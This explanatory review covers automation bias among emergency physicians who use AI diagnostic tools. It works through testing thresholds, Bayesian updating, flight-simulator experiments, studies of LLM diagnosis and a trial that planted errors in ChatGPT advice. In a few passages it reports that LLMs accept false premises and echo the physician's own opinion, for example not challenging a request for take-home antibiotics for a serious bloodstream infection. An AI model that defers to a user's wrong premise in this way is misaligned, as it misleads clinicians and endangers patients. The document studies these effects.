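# Automation bias in emergency physicians who use AI diagnostic tools

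## How emergency physicians decide whether to test, and where the algorithm comes in

Automation bias is the habit of trusting an automated output more than its accuracy warrants instead of checking for oneself. In an emergency department, that output is often reassuring, such as a low computed probability of disease, a "low risk" label, a "normal" reading of a heart tracing, or a chatbot's diagnosis of a harmless condition. The physician must then decide, with incomplete information and a full waiting room, whether to order more tests or send the patient home. Physicians may discharge someone with a dangerous disease if they let the output outweigh a worrying symptom, but ignoring a correct output exposes the patient to the costs and risks of unnecessary tests.

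Chester Shermer, a professor of emergency medicine, described one such decision in *Why I Open an AI After Difficult Cases*, published on May 26, 2026 in Op-Med, a collection of essays by members of the physicians' network Doximity. His patient was a 67-year-old man with chest pain that did not follow the usual pattern. The electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) was inconclusive, and the first blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, was negative. A decision-support tool in the hospital's electronic record labelled the man low risk and suggested discharge, but Shermer did not discharge him. The troponin level at four hours was high, and the man went for cardiac catheterization that night with a 90% blockage of the left anterior descending artery, which supplies the front of the heart.

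This is a good illustration but weak evidence. Shermer overrode the tool rather than deferring to it, and the case was published after he had proved right. He does not name the tool, give the probability behind its label, or say how many patients with the same label went home and stayed well. He argues that the tool's training was outdated and lagged behind newer research that sorts heart attacks by whether an artery is blocked. He may be right, but the tool may also have been working as well as such tools do, and the man may have been one of the few low-risk patients who have the disease anyway. The essay also promotes Doximity Ask, an AI product of the company that hosts it. Shermer recommends the product, and an invitation to use it follows his text.

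### From complaint to workup

The workup is the set of further tests a physician orders to confirm or exclude a diagnosis. The physician starts with a list of possible diagnoses. For chest pain, the list includes "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which kill quickly and respond to treatment: acute coronary syndrome (ACS), in which reduced blood flow to the heart causes or threatens to cause a heart attack; pulmonary embolism (PE), a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung; and a tear in the wall of the aorta. These may matter more to the decision about testing than a pulled muscle, even when a pulled muscle is far more likely.

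For each disease on the list the physician has, at least implicitly, a pretest probability: the estimated chance of the disease before a given test. New findings then move the estimate. How far a finding should move it depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the finding is in patients with the disease than in those without it. A ratio above 1 raises the probability, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it alone. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the arithmetic:

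post-test odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

Odds here are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9.

The physician also needs to know when to stop. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, a study of general practitioners, describes the standard account, published by Pauker and colleagues in 1980. Below a testing threshold, the disease is too unlikely to justify a test. Above a higher treatment threshold, the physician can treat without testing. A workup is needed only between the two thresholds. At the testing threshold, the expected benefit of finding and treating the disease equals the expected harm from the test and its false alarms. The testing threshold is therefore low for a deadly, treatable disease, and a risky test raises it.

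*Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* (Kline, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) puts the threshold for ACS at 2.0%. Suppose a physician thinks a patient has a 10% chance of ACS, and a reassuring output has a likelihood ratio of 0.15 (both likelihood ratios in this example are invented). The odds fall from 0.111 to 0.017, a probability of about 1.6%, and the patient can go home. If the patient also looks grey and unwell, and that sign has a likelihood ratio of 2, the probability becomes about 3.2% and the patient needs tests. If the physician dismisses the sign because of the output, the estimate stays at 1.6% and the patient goes home without tests.

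Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the tool's output did not already take the sign into account. If the patient's appearance was among the tool's inputs, counting it again would exaggerate the danger, and the physician would be right to let a reassuring output stand. If it was not, ignoring the sign discards information. Whether a physician has wrongly discounted a sign therefore depends partly on the tool's inputs.

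*The threshold model revisited* acknowledges that clinicians seldom use the model at the bedside, and suggests that they act on differing personal thresholds, which would explain some of the wide variation in practice. The model is still the best available standard for judging whether a given test was worth doing.

### What the machine outputs are, and when they arrive

While a laboratory analyser gives the physician a number to interpret, Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion* that AI tools supply an interpretation, in the form of a risk estimate or a suggested diagnosis, which enters directly into the physician's deliberation. The main kinds of tool differ in how early in the patient's care they give a result and how much information about the patient they use.

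A risk score usually comes after the physician has taken a history, examined the patient and seen the ECG, because somebody has to enter the findings. The score can leave out most of what the physician has learned. To build one such program, Kline and colleagues used data on 14,796 emergency patients with possible ACS. Staff had recorded 70 variables for each patient, and a statistical procedure selected eight: age, sex, race, sweating, a history of coronary disease, pain that worsens when the examiner presses on the chest, and two kinds of ECG change. For a new patient, the program finds everyone in the database with the same eight values and reports the share who had ACS. It cannot take account of any other finding, however alarming. A 41-year-old African-American woman with none of the warning features matched 439 earlier patients, of whom four had ACS, giving her a computed probability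 of 0.9%.

Kline and colleagues tried the program on 7,059 new patients. It put 1,670 of them, about 24%, below the 2% threshold, and 28 of those (1.7%) turned out to have ACS within 30 days. Three of the 28 died. The estimate was about right for this group, and using it could have spared many people a workup. But a physician who follows the threshold exactly will still miss some heart attacks, so a miss does not prove a reasoning error. An older equation put only 244 of the same patients below the threshold. Its median probability was 24%, compared with 5.5% for the matching program, so whether a patient counts as "low risk" can depend on which software the hospital bought. All 7,059 patients had a second blood test for heart damage eight hours after the first. A repeat test of this kind caught the disease in Shermer's patient.

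Alert software works in the background, scanning the record as staff enter vital signs and laboratory results. A warning can appear before the physician has met the patient or hours afterwards. The software has access only to what someone has typed in or measured. Physicians may also feel reassured when no alert appears, and how much reassurance is justified depends on the model. Sánchez cites a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in clinical use and scored 0.63 in an independent check. The measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. A coin toss scores 0.5. The program that Kline and colleagues tested scored 0.74, which they called only fair.

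The machine reading of an ECG is often the first algorithmic output available. The device prints its interpretation on the tracing, commonly within minutes of arrival, so a physician may read "normal" before speaking to the patient. The software analyses a few seconds of electrical signal and does not take into account the pain that prompted the recording. Machine readings of X-rays and scans come later, after the physician has decided to test, and the risk is that the physician ends the workup too soon after a negative result. Many of these programs look for only a short list of abnormalities, so a program trained to find bleeding in the brain gives no information about a tumour.

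A physician can consult a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text, at any point. The LLM receives either the physician's own summary or the notes in the record. If the physician has already decided that the patient's pallor is unimportant and leaves it out, the LLM will answer as if the patient had no pallor, and its answer may then look like independent confirmation of the physician's judgment. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that quality differed substantially between models and settings in studies of triage, the first sorting of patients by urgency. It also warns of fluent answers that conflict with a hospital's own protocols.

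### Automation bias, anchoring and the errors they produce

The idea of automation bias grew out of research on aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of software advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Under this definition, people show the bias when they use the machine's output as a mental shortcut instead of checking the evidence. A physician who examines the evidence, agrees with the machine and turns out to be wrong has made a mistake without showing the bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people who rely too heavily on automated outputs also discount information that contradicts them.

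Mosier and colleagues distinguish between omission and commission errors. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a sepsis alert does not fire and nobody measures the patient's lactate. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice despite evidence against it. The distinction is somewhat less clear when the output is reassuring. If Shermer had sent his patient home, he would have made a commission error by following an explicit and wrong suggestion, but the harm would have come from not ordering a test. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, citing earlier work, says automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine classifies a case as normal.

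Anchoring means staying too close to an early piece of information when later information should change the judgement. The idea is older than automation bias, and anchoring can happen without a machine. A triage nurse's note that reads "anxiety" can anchor a physician as firmly as any algorithm's output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, examines both biases as forms of undue reliance on algorithmic suggestions. A single mistake can involve both when the algorithm's output is also the first thing the physician learns.

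Anchoring depends on when information arrives, while automation bias depends on whether it came from a machine. Shermer's tool gave its label after the ECG and the first troponin test, so a physician who abandoned an existing suspicion because of it would have shown automation bias without anchoring on the tool's output. A physician who reads a computer's "normal ECG" at the start of the visit and never fully revises that first impression may be showing either bias or both. To separate them, an experimenter would have to vary when the advice arrives and, independently, whether physicians believe it came from a computer or a colleague. The difference matters in practice because showing the output later in the visit might prevent anchoring without reducing excessive trust in machines.

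### The case for listening to the machine

Deferring to the algorithm can still be reasonable. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so a physician who rejected all of it would also fail. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that the advice can be useful.

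The study used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and cut each record off at three points in the visit. At each point, o1, an LLM from OpenAI, and two experienced internists each listed up to five possible diagnoses from the same text. Two other internists graded the lists without being told whether a doctor or o1 had written them, and for most lists they could not tell. The figures below are the share of cases in which a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

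| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage this comes to 51 patients for the model and 42 and 38 for the two physicians. The gap was widest when the least information was available, and the differences were statistically significant only at the first two points. In another experiment in the paper, Brodeur and colleagues compared probability estimates, including pretest probability, from o1-preview, an early version of the model, with those of 553 practitioners on five primary care cases. The practitioners' estimates varied far more than the model's, and on a case of possible cardiac ischemia (poor blood supply to the heart) the model came much closer to the reference values for the probability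 after a test. A physician's own estimate may therefore be inaccurate even without the distortion that a reassuring output is supposed to cause.

It is unclear how far this carries over to the decision to discharge. The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) explains that its sample included only patients who were later admitted. False reassurance harms patients who look well enough to go home, and the study has no data on them. The comparison doctors were also internists. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* objects that emergency physicians have much more practice at listing possible diagnoses from very little information, so the gap at triage might be smaller against them.

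The result on dangerous diagnoses is less impressive than the headline result. Using 18 teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues counted how many of the cannot-miss diagnoses o1-preview listed from the triage information. The model listed a median of 92% of them per case, but in a quarter of cases it listed 62% or fewer, and it did not do significantly better than attending physicians or residents. This measure is arguably more relevant to a physician deciding whether to stop testing, because a model can usually list the correct diagnosis and still sometimes omit one that could kill the patient.

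The model and the physicians both worked from text alone, without seeing or hearing the patient. OpenAI released the model, o1, in December 2024, which Thomas Buckley, one of the study's lead authors, called "ancient history" in remarks reprinted in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients in a New Study*. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do as well or better. That seems likely for accuracy on written cases, but it doesn't tell us what physicians do with the answers.

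On this last question, the paper reuses older data, which are mixed. In one set of management cases, physicians with access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 41%, GPT-4 alone scored 42%, and physicians without it scored 34%. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield took the first two scores' closeness as a sign that doctors may unconsciously defer to the model. But in a set of diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while physicians who could consult it scored 76%, hardly above the 74% of those who could not. The similar management scores are also weak evidence of deference, because the physicians and GPT-4 could have gotten different things right.

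Xing's other complaint, that the paper does not analyse where or for whom the model fails, is harder to answer. At triage, o1's list did not include the correct diagnosis or one very close to it for 25 of the 76 patients. These misses might be spread evenly, or they might be concentrated among patients who are elderly, speak little English or have atypical symptoms. If they are concentrated, a physician who knew where could trust the model in most cases and keep testing in the rest.

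## Why a reassuring output can make a clinical sign count for less

A hypothetical 45-year-old woman comes to the emergency department short of breath. A program in the hospital's record system estimates her chance of pulmonary embolism (PE) at 1%. She fainted on the stairs that morning, but nobody has entered that in the record, so the estimate doesn't account for it. If the physician sends her home without a test for PE, the fainting may have failed to affect the decision in one of three ways. The physician may never have asked about fainting. The physician may have heard about it and blamed a skipped breakfast. Or the physician may have taken it as a warning and thought she probably needed a test, but discharged her anyway.

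All three failures leave much the same chart, with no test ordered and perhaps no mention of fainting, but they would need different remedies. A prompt to ask about fainting could help a physician who never asked, but not one who already believed the sign and failed to act on it. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, and each explains some of these failures better than others. Most of the original research involved either machines or physicians but not both, so applying the mechanisms to physicians who use AI tools is largely extrapolation.

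### Signs that nobody looks for

One mechanism is part of Mosier and colleagues' definition of automation bias, in which the machine's cue replaces a person's own search for information. Checking takes effort and the machine is usually right, so people stop checking. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) call this taking "the cognitive path of least resistance" in *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease medicine.

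*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on her research with Mosier, describes a test of the idea on 80 students using a simple flight simulator. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do, but it stayed silent for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

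The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92, although the correct information was on the same screen and Skitka had told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

These students had only brief training, and their mistakes harmed nobody, so their error rates are weak evidence about physicians. The pattern of their errors is more informative. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, but the aid made their performance much worse on the events it missed. If physicians behave the same way, they will ask fewer questions and examine patients less thoroughly after a reassuring output, and most of the findings they miss will be ones the tool did not prompt them to look for.

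Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, put more emphasis on attention. They argue that automation bias overlaps with complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that seems to be working, and that attention is central to both. On this account, a physician could look at the monitor after reading "low risk" and still not take in a pulse of 110. Neither an observer nor a record of what the physician looked at would reveal the failure. They conclude that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, so there is little reason to expect seniority to protect a physician.

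The attention account also predicts that physicians will miss more signs when something else competes for their attention. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes a study that fits this prediction, though it involved no machine. In the study, 25 physicians watched filmed consultations containing one or more complications, such as a wrong diagnosis suggested to them or a patient who spoke little English. They were more likely to miss key data when two complications were present, and the researchers suggested that the extra mental load was responsible.

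Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before verifying it and then ending the search. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, included it in his account of the thinking errors behind missed diagnoses. It differs from the substitution that Mosier and Skitka describe because it requires a diagnosis to accept. A bare "1%" doesn't explain the breathlessness, so it may discourage checking without ending the search for a diagnosis. A chatbot that replies "panic attack" offers an explanation, and once the physician accepts it, there is no obvious reason to ask about fainting. Premature closure would therefore lead physicians to ask fewer questions after a named benign diagnosis than after a low probability, even if the tools were equally accurate.

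*Assessment of Diagnostic Skills in Specialist Examinations* shows how many findings doctors can miss when the background information is misleading. Nine trainees saw patients whose cases had previously been misdiagnosed, after receiving the same kind of misleading information that had accompanied the real cases. They identified the key findings in 8 of 35 encounters (23%). When they were then asked direct, unbiased questions, they identified them in 29 (82%). The trainees could therefore recognize most of these findings but had failed to pick them up at first. The study was very small, and because the direct questions came second, some of the improvement may have come from having another look.

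### Signs that physicians notice but play down

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial value and adjust it too little, a bias they called anchoring. For the woman with breathlessness, the initial value is the program's 1%. The physician hears about the fainting and raises the estimate, but not far enough. Anchoring should also work in the other direction. If the program had shown 20%, the physician would probably lower the estimate too little after a normal finding and order unnecessary tests. A physician who discounts signs only after reassuring outputs is probably influenced by something other than anchoring, such as a wish to discharge the patient.

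The output may also change what the sign appears to mean. People tend to evaluate new information in a way that favours the option they already lean towards, an effect called predecisional information distortion. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016) studied it in family physicians in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*. If a panic attack is the leading diagnosis, fainting may start to look like a typical feature of panic.

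Researchers usually measure distortion as one number, the total advantage that the leading diagnosis receives. Nurek and Kostopoulou point out that this number combines two processes, strengthening the leading diagnosis and weakening its competitor. The difference matters when a physician decides whether to order a test. A physician who thinks fainting supports panic may still test for PE if they see that fainting also supports PE, but will not if they think it counts against PE.

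Anchoring and distortion can produce the same final estimate, but researchers could distinguish them by asking physicians separately how strongly fainting points to PE and how likely PE is overall. An anchored physician could answer the first question correctly and still give an overall estimate that is too low. A physician affected by distortion would get the first question wrong, and would answer it differently from a colleague who had not seen the output.

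An irrelevant detail can mislead doctors in a similar way even when no computer is involved. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which some written cases included a striking but irrelevant detail that strongly suggested a particular diagnosis. The doctors diagnosed these cases significantly less accurately than cases without such a detail. An AI tool's output may affect doctors simply as another striking detail, in which case the fact that it is automated would not add to the effect.

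Skitka's later experiments are evidence against the idea that people discount what they have seen because a computer disagrees. She wanted to know whether the students in the simulator had followed wrong instructions because they didn't check the gauges, or because they checked them and trusted the aid more. She gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other engine was failing. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Most students chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had made errors because they didn't check the gauges.

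Two further scenarios are closer to emergency medicine because one source raised an alarm and the other did not. In one, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. For half, the gauges indicated overheating while the computer reported no problem, even after a repeat check. This is roughly the position of a physician with a worrying sign and a reassuring output. The students tended to side with the gauges, with an average of −0.38. When the computer raised the alarm and the gauges were normal, the average was +0.36. The students tended to prefer the source that indicated a need for action, especially when a failure to act could release radioactivity.

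In the other scenario, about a car that might be overheating, students tended to follow either kind of warning when they could stop in a safe neighbourhood, but showed no systematic preference in a dangerous one, where stopping was also risky. Testing for PE also carries risks, since it can lead to a scan that uses radiation and injected dye. A physician worried about the scan may therefore be less inclined to act on an alarming sign than the students in the reactor scenario were.

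The scenarios suggest that a worrying sign can still influence a decision despite a reassuring computer output if both are in plain view. Their main weakness is that Skitka put the conflicting information side by side and stated how often each source was right, which rarely happens in real cases. In the emergency department, the output is already on the screen, but the physician has to find the sign and has no stated accuracy rate for something like a patient's account of fainting. The students were also choosing what to do in imaginary situations outside medicine.

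### Signs that physicians believe but do not act on

Shared responsibility is the explanation that best fits a physician who recognizes the danger but does not order a test. If the hospital's own software suggests discharge, the physician may no longer feel solely responsible for the decision. Fear of blame for overriding the software could also discourage testing.

The students in Skitka's simulator rated how far the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the tasks. Students who gave higher ratings tended to make more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). However, there were only 39 students, and they gave their ratings after the session, so those who had relied heavily on the aid may have been describing what they had done. The finding also concerns monitoring, so it is at least as much evidence that shared responsibility keeps people from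 looking as that it keeps them from acting.

In another experiment, Skitka compared students working alone with students working in pairs. Earlier research on groups suggested that two people might notice more, or that each might leave the work to the other. The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. This suggests that a colleague's presence does not undo reliance on a machine, but it does not show whether a physician feels less responsible because a machine is present.

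Convenience may also play a part. Schwartz and colleagues expect physicians to challenge an LLM less often when it recommends what they already want. Their example is an oral antibiotic that lets a patient leave hospital too early. In a crowded department, physicians often welcome advice that a patient is safe to discharge. An experiment could test this prediction by giving physicians the same advice when beds are free and when they are not.

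A physician can believe a sign and order no test without making an error. The patient may have refused the test, or the physician may have a higher personal threshold for testing. To identify this third failure, a researcher would need the physician's own probability estimate and threshold as well as the final order. Hospital records seldom contain the estimate or the threshold.

### A worked example

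The effect of underweighting a sign depends on how close the patient is to the testing threshold. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, a clinical trial protocol, explains a calculation that put the threshold for PE at 1.8%. The first test is usually D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolving clot. A positive result leads to a CT scan of the lung arteries, and when the probability of PE is below 1.8%, the expected harms of that scan outweigh its benefits. *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria*, a study in 13 emergency departments, used a target of 2.0%, as does the example below. The threshold depends on what goes into the model used to calculate it. Lessler, Isserman and colleagues (2010) built a new decision model in *Testing Low-Risk Patients for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism* to find out whether factors missing from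 the earlier calculation would give a better estimate.

The other numbers are illustrative. The program gives the woman a 1% chance of PE, and fainting has a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose that 30% of patients with PE have fainted, compared with 10% of those without it, and that 10,000 patients receive the same 1% estimate:

| | PE | No PE | Chance of PE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fainted | 30 | 990 | 2.9% |
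| Did not faint | 70 | 8,910 | 0.8% |
| All patients | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0% |

The program's output is right for the 10,000 patients as a group, but the woman is one of the 1,020 who fainted. Their chance of PE is 2.9%, which is above the threshold, so she should have a test. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since fainting changes the odds of PE from 1 to 99 into 3 to 99, or about 2.9%.

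Now suppose the physician gives the fainting less weight than it deserves. The logarithm of the odds is a convenient scale for this because evidence adds up on it. If *w* is the weight that the physician gives the sign, then:

log(post-test odds) = log(pretest odds) + *w* × log(likelihood ratio)

At a weight of 1, the physician updates fully on the sign, and at 0 ignores it. With a weight of 0.5, the physician multiplies the odds by the square root of 3, about 1.7, instead of by 3. The estimate then rises from 1% to only 1.7%, which is below both the 2% threshold and the stricter 1.8% threshold, so the woman goes home without a test. To reach the 2% threshold, the physician has to give the fainting a weight of at least 0.64.

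In these terms, a physician who never asks about fainting keeps an estimate of 1%, one who plays the fainting down reaches 1.7%, and one who believes it reaches the correct estimate of 2.9% but still orders nothing.

The same habit would do less damage with a stronger sign. If the likelihood ratio were 10, a physician who gave the sign full weight would reach a probability of 9.2%, and one who gave it half weight would reach 3.1%. Both would order a test. Underweighting changes the decision mainly when a moderate sign would take the patient just over the testing threshold. In those cases the harm to an average patient is fairly small, because the benefits and harms of testing are equal at the threshold. Sending home all 1,020 patients who fainted would miss 30 clots and spare 990 people a test that would not have helped them. The decision analysis still favours testing, but deciding against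 it would not be absurd.

### When the sign is already in the estimate

If somebody had entered the fainting before the program produced its estimate, the 1% would already include it. Without the fainting, the estimate would have been about 0.3%, and the likelihood ratio of 3 would have raised it to 1%. A physician who multiplied by 3 again would count the same finding twice, arrive at 2.9%, and order a test the woman did not need. The physician would then be right to defer to the program, even if they appeared to be ignoring a worrying symptom.

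The program's estimate can also partly account for a sign the program never received. Suppose the program received a fast pulse and a low oxygen level but not the fainting, and that these three findings tend to occur together in patients with large clots. The estimate would then already reflect some of the information in the fainting. The correct likelihood ratio for the fainting would be the one that applies among patients with the same pulse and oxygen level, which might be 1.7 instead of 3. The physician who gave the fainting half its weight would now be right, and an observer who knew only the textbook ratio of 3 would wrongly call this bias.

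The PERC rule, a checklist for ruling out PE, has inputs that are unusually easy to see. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* lists eight criteria: age under 50, a pulse under 100, oxygen saturation above 94%, no swelling in one leg, no coughing of blood, no recent injury or surgery, no previous clot, and no use of estrogen. If the software reports that a patient meets all eight and the physician then notices a swollen leg, the physician should correct the entry, because the patient no longer meets the rule. Fainting is not on the list, so it could justify a further adjustment.

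Even the PERC rule's result already depends on the physician's own suspicion. In the original study, Kline and colleagues applied the rule to patients whose physician had judged, on overall impression, that the chance of PE was below 15%. Among those who met all eight criteria, 1.4% had PE (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 3%). *Guidelines for the Initial Assessment of Respiratory Distress in the Emergency Department* also reserves the rule for patients in whom clinical suspicion is low. If the fainting had already influenced the physician's first impression, adding it again would count it twice, but if the physician learned of it later, the patient may never have qualified for the rule.

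Other tools give physicians much less information about how they produce a result. The screen may show a risk without listing the inputs, and when a field is blank, the physician may not know whether the software treated the symptom as absent or unknown. A complex model can also pick up a sign indirectly through other data. Schwartz and colleagues note that developers often do not document what their LLMs learned from, and that it is not possible to meaningfully explain how a model with billions of parameters reached an answer.

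LLMs can also lead a physician to count a reassuring opinion twice. If a physician types "anxious patient, low suspicion of PE" and the answer agrees, the answer partly reflects the physician's own opinion. Schwartz and colleagues write that LLMs tend to accept a false premise in a user's question instead of correcting it. In one test they cite, ChatGPT did not challenge a request for take-home antibiotics for a patient with a serious bloodstream infection. Newer models may accept false premises less often.

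Suppose a physician doesn't know whether the estimate includes the sign and considers both possibilities equally likely. The woman's probability is then midway between 1% and 2.9%, or just under 2%, and the physician could reasonably skip the test. Carelessly giving the sign half its weight would produce a similar result. A decision that looks like bias may therefore be a sensible response to poor information about the tool. In that case, the best remedy would be for the developer to state what the tool uses.

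### When the estimate itself is wrong

So far the example has assumed that the program is well calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the patients it places at 1% risk have the disease. Suppose the true figure is 3%. The woman is then above the threshold before anyone considers the fainting, which raises her chance of PE to about 8.5%. A physician who accepts the 1% and gives the fainting its full weight will get 2.9%, which is far too low but still leads to the right decision. A physician who accepts the 1% but gives the fainting half its weight will get 1.7% and send her home. Poor calibration and underweighting both lower the estimate here, so together they do more harm than either would alone.

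If the program overestimates risk, the effects reverse. If the true figure is 0.3% instead of 1%, the fainting raises the woman's chance to only about 0.9%. The physician who gives the fainting full weight then orders an unnecessary test, while the one who underweights it makes the right decision by luck. The result of a single decision is therefore a poor guide to how well the physician reasoned.

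Physicians can't easily detect poor calibration from individual patients. If the true risk among patients with a reassuring estimate is 3%, 97 of every 100 will still be free of the disease, so the tool will seem reliable. This happened with the sepsis model that scored 0.63 in an independent check. According to Sánchez, nobody noticed in routine use that its calibration had deteriorated. The area under the curve does not reveal the problem either, because it depends only on how the scores rank patients. Halving every patient's probability would leave the area unchanged but put many more patients below the threshold.

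### How to tell bias from sound deference

Sánchez describes two patterns of reliance on AI. In calibrated reliance, clinicians form their own ideas first, weigh the output alongside the other evidence, and investigate any conflict. In uncalibrated reliance, they anchor on the output and defer to it when they disagree. Sánchez presents these as the ends of a continuum, not as observed types of clinician. The descriptions are useful, but the patterns are hard to tell apart in practice, because a physician who investigates a disagreement and then accepts the output makes the same decision as one who accepts it without thinking.

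The clearest test would change only what physicians know about the tool. An experimenter could give them the case of the woman who fainted, along with the 1% estimate, and tell a randomly chosen half that the program had used the fainting and the other half that it had not. All the physicians would then estimate the chance of PE and say whether they would order a test. Physicians who defer for good reasons should answer about 1% in the first group and 2.9% in the second. If both groups stay close to 1%, the second group is giving the output too much weight.

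That result would show that physicians deferred too much to the output, but not why, since anchoring on any number could produce it. A smaller effect when physicians believed the 1% came from an equally accurate colleague would point to automation bias. Asking them separately how strongly fainting suggests PE would show whether their judgment of the sign had been distorted, and comparing their estimates with what they ordered would identify those who believed the sign but did not act on it. Physicians would need to question an actor playing the patient to test whether they fail to ask about fainting, because a written case that mentions it cannot detect that failure.

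Another test is whether people respond to how reliable the source is. In Skitka's scenarios, students did so when she told them the reliabilities, and their deference to the computer was mostly rational. In her simulator, however, students followed wrong instructions even though they knew the gauges were always right, and no weighing of the two sources could justify that. It could still have been reasonable not to check the gauges every time, because the aid was usually correct and the joystick task needed constant attention. Checking less often can be a sensible policy but will sometimes lead to a decision that can't be justified, and physicians who look after several patients at once face the same trade-off.

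Physicians who defer rationally should also trust a source more after it has been right many times. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* found that a run of correct suggestions did not make people more willing to accept the next one. People may accept suggestions out of habit and pay little attention to the source's record. But the run may also have been too short to change a reasonable person's mind, so the finding is suggestive at most.

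Hospitals could look for a similar pattern in their own data. After a hospital introduces a risk tool, physicians who use it well should respond less to the signs it includes, because the estimate already accounts for them. They should respond as strongly as before to signs it leaves out, except where those overlap with the included signs. If physicians used to test for PE because a patient had fainted, and stopped doing so after the hospital installed a tool that does not include fainting, that would be evidence of automation bias. The comparison would work only if staff still recorded fainting as carefully as before, and physicians who have stopped asking about a symptom will not record it.

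## Experiments that give physicians wrong diagnostic advice on purpose

A good diagnostic tool seldom gives wrong advice, and when it does, the emergency physician has no way of knowing. To study how physicians respond to wrong advice, researchers therefore create it themselves. They write cases with a known diagnosis, attach advice from an AI tool, and make the advice wrong in some of the cases. For example, some physicians might see the suggestion "pulmonary embolism" with the case of a breathless woman who fainted, while others see "panic attack" with the same case. If the researchers assign the versions at random, a large difference between the two groups' answers probably comes from the advice.

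The measured effect of wrong advice depends on the comparison group. Correct advice usually helps physicians do better than they would alone. The difference between physicians who receive correct advice and those who receive wrong advice therefore includes both the benefit of the correct advice and the harm of the wrong advice. To measure the harm separately, an experiment needs a group of physicians who receive no advice.

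### Wrong advice against correct advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published by Qazi and colleagues in NEJM AI in 2026, reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had access to the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

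The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), describes the scoring. Physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the answers as a percentage.

Physicians who received advice without planted errors scored 84.9% on average, and those who received advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. On the leading diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. The averages and differences are the same in the preprint and the published article, but the preprint's 95% confidence interval for the main result is wider, from 8.3 to 19.7 points.

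These averages probably understate the effect of each piece of wrong advice, because they appear to cover all six cases and the advice was wrong in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points in each case where it appeared. Scores in the group with errors also varied much more (a standard deviation of 30.5 against 19.7), as one would expect if physicians did well on some cases and badly on others. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The rest could hardly have been misled by its recommendations, so the effect on those who consulted it was presumably larger still.

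Wrong advice lowered scores in the trial, but not every lost point may have been due to automation bias, since some physicians may have checked the findings and still found the wrong recommendation convincing. The argument for calling it bias is that the protocol required errors that trained doctors should be able to spot. The trial had no third group working without AI, which would have shown how often physicians get these cases right unaided. Everyone had taken the 20 hours of training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it was not enough. A later trial tested whether a nudge would work better.

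### Wrong advice against no advice

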